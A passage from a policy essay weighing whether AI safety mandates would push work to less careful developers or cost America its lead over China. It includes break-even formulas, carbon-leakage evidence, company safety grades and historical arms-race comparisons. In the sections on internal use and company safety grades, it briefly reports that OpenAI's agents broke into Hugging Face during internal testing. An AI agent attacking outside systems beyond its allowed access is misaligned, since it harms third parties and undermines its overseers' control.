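A delay would probably move some use of AI to other developers, but frontier development is much harder to move. Customers can switch models within days, and many American firms have already switched to cheaper Chinese ones without a mandate. OpenAI warned that safety laws would drive people out of California and might drive the company out of Europe, but it stayed in both and tried to change the laws. Displacement could still cancel a mandate's safety gains if enough work moved and became much riskier, but nobody has measured how much AI work would move or how much riskier it would become.

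### How much displacement would cancel the gain?

Suppose a mandate halves the risk from the work it covers, but a share *s* of that work moves to developers who make it three times as risky as before. If the total risk was 1 before the mandate, it becomes:

**New risk = 0.5 × (1 − s) + 3 × s = 0.5 + 2.5s**

The total is below 1 when *s* is below 0.2, so the mandate reduces risk if less than 20% of the work moves. Risk falls by a quarter if 10% moves and rises by a quarter if 30% moves.

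More generally, let *k* be the fraction of the original risk that remains in covered work, and *m* the risk of displaced work as a multiple of the original. Then:

**Break-even share = (1 − k) ÷ (m − k)**

| The mandate cuts covered risk by | Displaced work is 1.5 times as risky | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% | 9% |

A weak mandate that cuts risk by only 10% does net harm once about 5% of the work has moved to developers who triple the risk. A stricter mandate can lose more work before it does net harm, though it may also drive more away.

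None of the three inputs is known. Nobody can yet tell whether a rule has halved the risk, published comparisons of developers only rank them, and no country has had an assurance mandate long enough to show how much work would leave. The formula also treats all work as equally risky, but moving the training of a new frontier model could add far more to the risk of catastrophe than moving a shop's customer-service chatbot to another company.

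### Four routes

| Route | What has to move | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to a rival outside the rule | Spending, and the software that calls the model | Days for simple uses, longer for complex ones |
| A company moves work abroad | Computing, staff and capital | Months for staff or rented computing, often years for new data centres |
| Users turn to open-weight models | A downloaded file, and computing to run it | Days |
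| A company keeps its strongest model for internal use | Nothing leaves the company, but computing shifts from customers to its own staff | At once |

The best evidence on customers comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It counts tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Fortune (2026) reported in August that American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen from roughly 70% to 30% in a year. By mid-July, Chinese models were processing 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through the service.

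Price was the main reason customers switched to Chinese models. Xu Chao, in *便宜又能打* ("Cheap and capable"), cites an OpenRouter estimate that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM 5.2 that month, and the number of customers using the model through the cloud company Vercel grew about 80-fold in its first full week.

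These figures show how fast customers can switch models, but they exaggerate how much American developers have lost. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own services and consumer apps, and that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for the tasks customers pay most for. Total traffic has also grown so much that in one week of November 2026, the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine handled 19 trillion tokens, more than the 7 trillion the entire platform handled in a week a year earlier. Much of the Chinese models' traffic must therefore be new work rather than work taken from American models.

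A mandate would give customers a different reason to switch by delaying American models. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom Xu quotes, estimates that the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best American ones. If that is right, an American developer that released a model three months late would usually still have the better product, but it might not after a year's delay.

Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is weak evidence of how customers react to losing access. On 12 June the American government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (eWeek, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). It restored Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).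 Use of GLM 5.2 grew quickly in the same month, but the model was new and cheap, so its use would probably have grown anyway. Customers had also had Fable 5 for only a few days before the withdrawal, so few could have come to depend on it.

Much of the switching so far has been to open-weight models, and this switching is the hardest to prevent because a regulator cannot recall the models. But a firm that downloads an existing open-weight model does not make it more available to criminals, who could already get it. The switch adds danger later if it brings the less careful developer money or users that help it build a stronger model. A developer may earn little when other companies run its models, and Yicai Global reports that Chinese developers are struggling to make money from their traffic.

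A frontier developer needs huge amounts of computing power, which slows any move abroad. Carlsmith points out that this computing power comes from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. He adds that the leverage weakens as methods improve, because any computing power that escapes control can do more. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then two years from now a developer abroad with the best methods could match one of today's models using a ninth of the computing power.

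A company that moves abroad might also remain subject to its home government's rules. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in America's use of export controls. A government willing to use that power could probably stop a company from sending a model abroad to escape a mandate.

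The fourth route is to withhold a model from the public, which would let a company avoid a mandate that covers only public release without relocating. Anthropic held back its strongest model, the first Mythos model, for a time because of its hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected partners. It did so out of caution, not because of a mandate, but a company could do the same to avoid a rule.

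Keeping a model in-house protects the public from some misuse, but not from the model itself. OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A mandate can cover internal use too, so that developers can't avoid it by keeping models in-house. The scheme by Lifland and colleagues that reserves 70% of computing for customers would also limit internal use, since a company could not devote most of its chips to a model that only its own staff could use.

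### What happened with carbon

Economists have studied displacement in environmental policy for decades. Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions that a climate policy causes outside the area it regulates, usually expressed as a percentage of the cut inside that area. At 25% leakage, a country that cuts 100 tonnes causes another 25 tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions fall by 75 tonnes. The policy raises global emissions only if leakage exceeds 100%.

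*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. In 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Leakage is negative when, for example, cleaner technology spreads to places without the policy. In the AI example above, leakage is 27% when a little under 5% of the work moves and reaches 100% when 20% moves.

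Predicted leakage depends partly on how much of the world a scheme covers, falling by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional ten points of global emissions covered. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness is 28% if Europe acts alone and 3% if China joins it. Border taxes and similar protections cut predicted leakage by about nine points. Predicted leakage is also about 17 points lower in models that simulate the whole economy than in other models, though earlier reviews found the opposite.

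Studies of observed outcomes find less leakage, except in investment. Emissions trading schemes had no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, perhaps partly because Europe gave vulnerable industries free permits. But the schemes did push new investment elsewhere, especially in industries that can move easily. China's pilot schemes had this effect even though permits averaged only about $5 a tonne, so a cheap rule can still affect where companies expand.

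The evidence is less clear on whether companies shift emissions between their own sites. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014. Chen and colleagues report that the published version found no significant shift out of Europe, but that companies in the Chinese pilots did move emissions to sister firms. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* cites one study that did find leakage from the European scheme and another that found it from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

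The wider research on "pollution havens", places whose weak rules attract dirty industry, also finds real but modest effects. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most, but for the average industry those costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the Clean Air Act amendments led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, so they do not seem to have been looking mainly for the weakest rules.

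AI differs from heavy industry in ways that could make leakage either more or less likely. Steel buyers who switch to a foreign supplier have to ship the steel across a border, but a software company can change its AI supplier by editing a few lines of code. Electricity is a closer match, because buyers can get it from a neighbouring state through existing wires. One model of California's scheme predicts 45% leakage through electricity trade, although the observed effect across American schemes is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Frontier development is harder to move than purchases of AI or electricity, and so few companies do it that one rule could cover most of them.

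An assurance mandate also gives customers a much stronger reason to switch suppliers than a carbon price does, because it can keep a model off the market altogether, while a carbon price makes steel somewhat more expensive. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but the risk from an AI model depends on who runs it, so a small amount of displacement could matter more for AI.

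### What companies threatened and what they did

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI wrote in a letter that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Fortune (2024) described this as a claim that companies would leave, but OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would leave.

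Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill would still apply to companies that left (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the disagreement was never tested.

Companies then had more success lobbying than they could have had by leaving. Lawmakers weakened SB 53, the bill that did become law, after pressure from the technology industry (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to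 block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the code but continued to operate in Europe. Companies released some products late there, a much smaller step than leaving.

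This is good evidence that developers exaggerate how readily they will leave, but weak evidence about how they would respond to an assurance mandate. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act makes developers wait for approval, so the laws gave them little reason to leave. A rule that kept a company's best model off the market for a year would give it a much stronger reason. Companies might also move new investment elsewhere without announcing it, as they did under the carbon schemes, and keep their headquarters where they are.

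### Are the other developers less careful?

The most detailed public comparison of AI companies' safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | Based in | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
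| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

On these grades, a customer who left Anthropic for DeepSeek would be choosing a much less careful developer. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. But nationality is a poor guide to how careful a developer is, since xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral, which is subject to the EU's AI Act, came last. A mandate could therefore also make displaced work safer by moving it to a more careful developer, as would happen if an American mandate drove customers from xAI to Google DeepMind because only Google DeepMind could pass.

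The grades partly measure how much each company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rely largely on public documents, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Those four companies took the bottom four places. Companies that disclose less may well be less careful, but a company could also take precautions without publishing them.

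The scores also cannot be converted into the multiple that the break-even formula needs, because risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how careful its developer is. OpenAI's score is almost five times DeepSeek's, but that does not make DeepSeek's work five times as risky. A careless developer with a weaker model may be less dangerous for now than a more careful one at the frontier. OpenAI had the second-highest score, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even the leaders scored poorly on preparing for threats to human survival. None of the nine developers got better than a D+ on this in the published table, and six got an F.

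### When everyone has to follow the same rule

The displacement argument depends on developers being about as careful without a mandate as they are now, but competition may make them less careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some of them cited competitors. Several leading companies have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if their rivals stop at the same time. A company that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to one that skips them, unless a mandate requires both to do the tests.

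There are signs that binding rules help. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, though the institute says the frameworks still sometimes lack numerical limits and independent audits. The deadlines may not have been the only reason, and publishing a fuller framework does not prove that a company has become more careful.

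In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. That is a good reason to be wary of letting Anthropic write the rules, but it does not make the tests less useful. A rule that burdens careful developers less than careless ones is also less likely to move work to the careless ones.

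A rule that applied to every frontier model sold in America, wherever its developer was based, would leave American customers fewer legal ways to avoid it, but it would not stop a foreign developer from selling elsewhere. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, argues that no other country can produce a frontier model. If so, an American rule would cover nearly all of the most dangerous work at first, but other countries might catch up during a long delay.

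Work that moves outside a mandate could still become safer. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies subject to carbon schemes also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover. Developers outside an AI mandate might likewise adopt safety methods that covered developers had published, particularly if these were cheap to use. Suppose this made displaced work twice as risky as it was before the mandate, instead of three times. If the mandate halved the risk of covered work, total risk would then stay the same with 33% of the work displaced, instead of 20%.

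## Would delay forfeit a strategic advantage?

A delay of a few months would probably shrink America's lead over China but not end it. By most measurements, the lead is four to nine months, and slower American progress also slows Chinese developers, because they learn from American models. A delay of a year or more could let China pull ahead. Nobody knows whether America could then recover, and the harm from delay depends more on that than on the exact size of the lead.

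The strategic argument against delay depends on four claims: China is close behind America, a delay would let it pass, being passed would cause serious military or political harm, and the harm would be irreversible. All four have to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China is close enough to pass, a 20% chance that a particular delay lets it do so, a 50% chance that this causes serious harm, and a 10% chance that the harm is irreversible. The delay then creates a 0.8% chance of an irreversible loss. If that loss is valued at $5 trillion, it adds $40 billion to the expected cost of delay.

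The cost of delay could be unbounded only if America lost its lead permanently. If it could regain the lead, the cost would add up each month only until it did.

### How close is China?

Saying that a Chinese model is six months behind usually means that an American model was equally capable six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many tests. It estimates test difficulty and model capability together, so a good result on an easy test counts for little. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

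The American government's testing centre, CAISI, uses a similar method. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. At hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

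The gap looks wider on tests that developers have not seen. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a well-known public test, it scored 75%, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 90% for Mythos Preview. The private test may be harder, but developers can also tune their models to public tests.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to close most of the gap with the US. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) scored it level with GPT-5.5 overall and second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 on office work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought only weeks of it remained, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model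 reduces AI gap with U.S*.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, showed how much this depends on the choice of tests. The pseudonymous analyst put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The first index gives 58% of its weight to programming and to tasks that models carry out as agents, which are Kimi K3's strengths. In advanced mathematics, the model was still behind an American one that was seven months old.

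Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models 41 known software flaws to exploit. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

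These figures measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. For a mandate, it matters more how long Chinese models will take to match today's American ones. scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its limited release in April 2026, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. Anthropic's staff had used some version of the model for six weeks before that release, so the true gap may be longer.

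| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
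| scaling01, July 2026 | Time for China to match Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A small difference in scores can still represent many months of work, especially on tests where most models do well.

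Evidence on the US lead over Chinese models was still mixed in late 2026. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. But in November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, though it may be quite different in hacking or mathematics than in office work.

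### The lead in chips

America's advantage in computing power is larger and probably more durable. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that America has seven times as much computing power as China and that the gap is widening. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so they rent or smuggle advanced chips. The Chinese government also restricts purchases from the American chip maker Nvidia because it wants companies to buy domestic chips, which Wang thinks will take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

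China would have little trouble powering the chips if it had them. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, ten times as much as America did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) forecasts little narrowing of the gap in capabilities for two or three years, but its forecast is much less certain after that, when China may have better chips of its own.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it makes a slowdown strategically acceptable. As AI takes over more work, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces, and it keeps that advantage during a delay.

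Dean and Larsen's proposed cap shows how much room this could give. Call China's total computing power 1 and America's 9, and suppose Chinese companies spend 66% of theirs on making models more capable. If American companies could spend only 15%, they would still have about twice as much computing power for this research (1.35 against 0.66). But American companies compete with each other. If three had equal shares, each would have 0.45, less than a single Chinese project that pooled the whole country's chips. Parrack considers that possibility and the risk that export controls fail. A long delay also gives methods time to improve, and Carlsmith has pointed out that as they do, control over chips gives a government less leverage.

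### Why American delay slows China too

A month of delay would not necessarily shorten America's lead by a month. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from America. They benefit from American work through espionage, smuggled chips, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and the use of American models in their research. Lifland and colleagues see this dependence as a reason for America to slow down even without an agreement, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

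Nobody has measured how much a delay in American AI would also delay China. The best evidence is patchy, and concerns how much developers gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI examined smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test, but only by a factor of several on a science test. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the computing power needed by several times. That would help a great deal, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

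Ideas also spread without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that people exaggerate the effect. Beren says developers use distilled data mostly to give a model a start, and the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 this way without any distilled reasoning, though that version worked less well. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write training data, as American companies do, but they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

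In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning, and adds that Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3. Lambert's earlier Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, put more weight on how fast distillation can help a developer catch up in an area where it has little of its own to build on.

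The Chinese military is nonetheless interested in distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers on how to distil step-by-step reasoning and avoid detection, many of them by researchers with ties to the armed forces or the defence industry. These papers are good evidence of intent but little evidence of results. A White House memo in April 2026 stated that distilled models don't match the performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing a Chinese model's hacking ability. If Lebovic is right, Chinese developers are adding substantial improvements of their own, and an American delay would slow them less than if they relied on distillation alone.

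Most of this dispute is about what would happen if China lost access to American models altogether. A delay has a milder effect, because Chinese developers can keep learning from the American models already on sale.

The effect also depends on what the mandate delays. If it delays a model's release, the maker can keep using the model for research while Chinese developers cannot distil it, so the lead might even grow. Amodei's speed limit would restrict research but not sales, so Chinese developers who got around the maker's access rules could use the model for research that the maker had to postpone.

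### Spending the lead

As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, recounts, Amodei argued in the first pacing essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. That makes the lead a budget, and each delay spends some of it:

**Lead left = starting lead − delay × (1 − share of the delay that China also suffers)**

Suppose America starts six months ahead of China, and a 90-day wait sets its progress back by three months. If China does not slow, one wait reduces the lead to three months. If the same wait follows every new generation of models, the second wait eliminates the lead and the third puts China three months ahead. The table shows what happens if China slows as well.

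| Waits so far | China does not slow | China slows by a third as much | China slows by half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 2 | Level | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 3 | 3 months behind | Level | 1.5 months ahead |
| 4 | 6 months behind | 2 months behind | Level |

A 90-day wait would probably shorten America's lead by less than this, because researchers would keep working with older models. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimates for repeated waits, America would still be about four months ahead when AI could automate AI research, and 1 to 2.5 months ahead when it could do nearly all white-collar work, even if China did not slow down. A one-year delay, which Dean and Larsen expect from their cap, would eliminate the six-month lead unless China were delayed by more than six months.

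The entries in which America falls behind are less certain than the others. Chinese developers can get close to the leader by copying, but distillation needs an existing model to copy. Epoch AI points out that copying mainly helps a developer catch up, and that to overtake, a developer must find better methods faster than richer rivals do.

Better security would lengthen America's lead over China, but each month of delay could then use up more of that lead. Suppose each month of American delay slows Chinese developers by half a month, so that a six-month lead lasts through 12 months of delay. America then stops all distillation and theft, and its lead grows to nine months. If China now relies entirely on its own work, an American delay no longer slows it, and the nine-month lead lasts through only nine months of delay.

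An agreement that slowed the United States and China equally would preserve the US lead. Lifland wants one because making superintelligence safe would require a slowdown longer than the lead. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but would keep the export controls. He welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up for the two countries to report AI incidents.

### A model of the race

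*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses how careful a leading team can be without losing the race. In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. At a care level of 0.6, a team's AI has a 60% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

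A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number that measures how much it hates losing. With an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When two equally hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

**Care = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

The leader can be careful only up to the point where its rival would start cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a care level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

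Amodei's rule, that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead, matches the case where enmity is 1. When enmity is lower, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because its rival would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. Anything that makes losing more tolerable to China, such as a credible promise to share AI's benefits, could therefore allow more time for safety work.

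Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can raise the risk, as can teams knowing more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is close behind has more reason to take chances. The race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking, because the leader is then less likely to have a close rival.

The model assumes a single race with one prize, in which teams cannot copy each other. It also leaves out any government that could make its companies take the same precautions, as an assurance mandate would. The model helps explain why a narrow lead is dangerous, but it is too simple to show how dangerous the real lead is.

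### What would being second cost?

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, which he thinks American companies are taking care to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has stressed the competition for markets and standards. *America's AI Action Plan*, which Sacks signed with two other officials in 2025, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On this view, delay could do harm even while American models remained the best, because foreign companies and governments would build on whatever was available. That worry is reasonable for chips and data centres, which last for years, but weaker for models, since many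 customers can switch between them within days.

Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A country with a better model still needs people to find the minerals for drones, run the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment to the war. China might have the better model and weaker forces, or the reverse. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one country do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling weapons or power grids with cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from.

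A lead would probably matter soonest in hacking, because it needs few factories or soldiers. In tests of Kimi K3, the best American models could do things that the best Chinese model could not. If the positions were reversed, a few months could matter a lot, since the country with the better model could find flaws in the other's systems first. That supports part of Amodei's argument, though an advantage in cyberattacks is far from military domination.

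Racing could also provoke the conflict that America wants to avoid. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. A larger American lead would make them more afraid. An estimate of the strategic risk from delay should therefore subtract any risk of war that the delay removes.

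### Could America recover?

The argument that delay would forfeit an advantage permanently relies on AI improving itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A country could gain one if its AI improved itself so fast that a rival a few months behind could no longer compete.

A lead in AI can become a larger advantage in capability even if it stays the same length in time. scaling01 estimates that the length of programming tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can do tasks 2.8 times as long. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, a six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Epoch AI adds that companies with the most computing power can run more copies of the best AI to do research, which may widen the gap further.

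A lead like that might still not be decisive. The leading country would have to turn it into weapons or political control before its rival stole the model or caught up, and both America and China have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The leading country would also need an AI that obeyed it. Bauschard finds it contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey whichever government builds it first. If neither country could control such a system, winning the race would not give either a lasting advantage.

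Given these objections, a permanent loss is less likely but still possible. Even supporters of restraint such as Carlsmith worry that restraint could concentrate power.

### Earlier races

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people misread China's capabilities when they expect it to win if America slows down. Vagle compares this to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles.

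In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and historians now think the Soviets had about four missiles ready to fire. America had dozens, and it went on to build 1,000 new Minuteman missiles anyway. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviets were so far behind.

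The analysts were wrong partly because they estimated what Soviet factories could build and had few photographs of what the factories did build. The Air Force, which stood to get many of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. A mistake that large is less likely with released Chinese AI models, because anyone can test them, but more likely with a secret model or a forecast of how fast China would advance if America slowed down.

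American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953. They tested one the following month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, had given them details of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and they built a close copy. Anyone who considered only what Soviet scientists could invent themselves would have expected the bomb to take longer.

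The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because the American government considered holding back. In October 1949 a committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the weapon, but President Truman ordered work to continue in January 1950. America tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a much smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later. Soviet scientists had started work on their bomb before Truman's decision, so a year's delay in the American programme might well have let them test one first.

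Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory that America set up to speed work on the hydrogen bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited to develop it. America already had a large stock of atomic bombs, and York thought it would have caught up soon after any Soviet hydrogen bomb test. A longer lead, America's four years as the only country with atomic bombs, had not stopped the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin. But a lost lead in AI may be harder to win back, because an AI model, unlike a hydrogen bomb, can help to build its successor.

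## Could a temporary delay become permanent?

A temporary delay to frontier AI is unlikely to become permanent, but it could easily last years longer than planned. Molecular biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments after about seven months. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors for about thirty years because of high costs and weak demand as well as regulation. Legislators can cap the length of a delay, but if it ends before anyone has shown that a model is safe, they must either allow the model anyway or extend the delay.

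### Why a halt might not end

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks there is a considerable chance that society would in practice ban AI development indefinitely. Barnett's examples of lasting bans include restrictions on work with human genomes, which governments may never lift unless the rules become impossible to enforce. If the same happened with AI, the cost of delay would have no limit. Bostrom expects other new technologies to increase the risk to humanity even without superintelligence, so people would not be safe under a permanent ban either.

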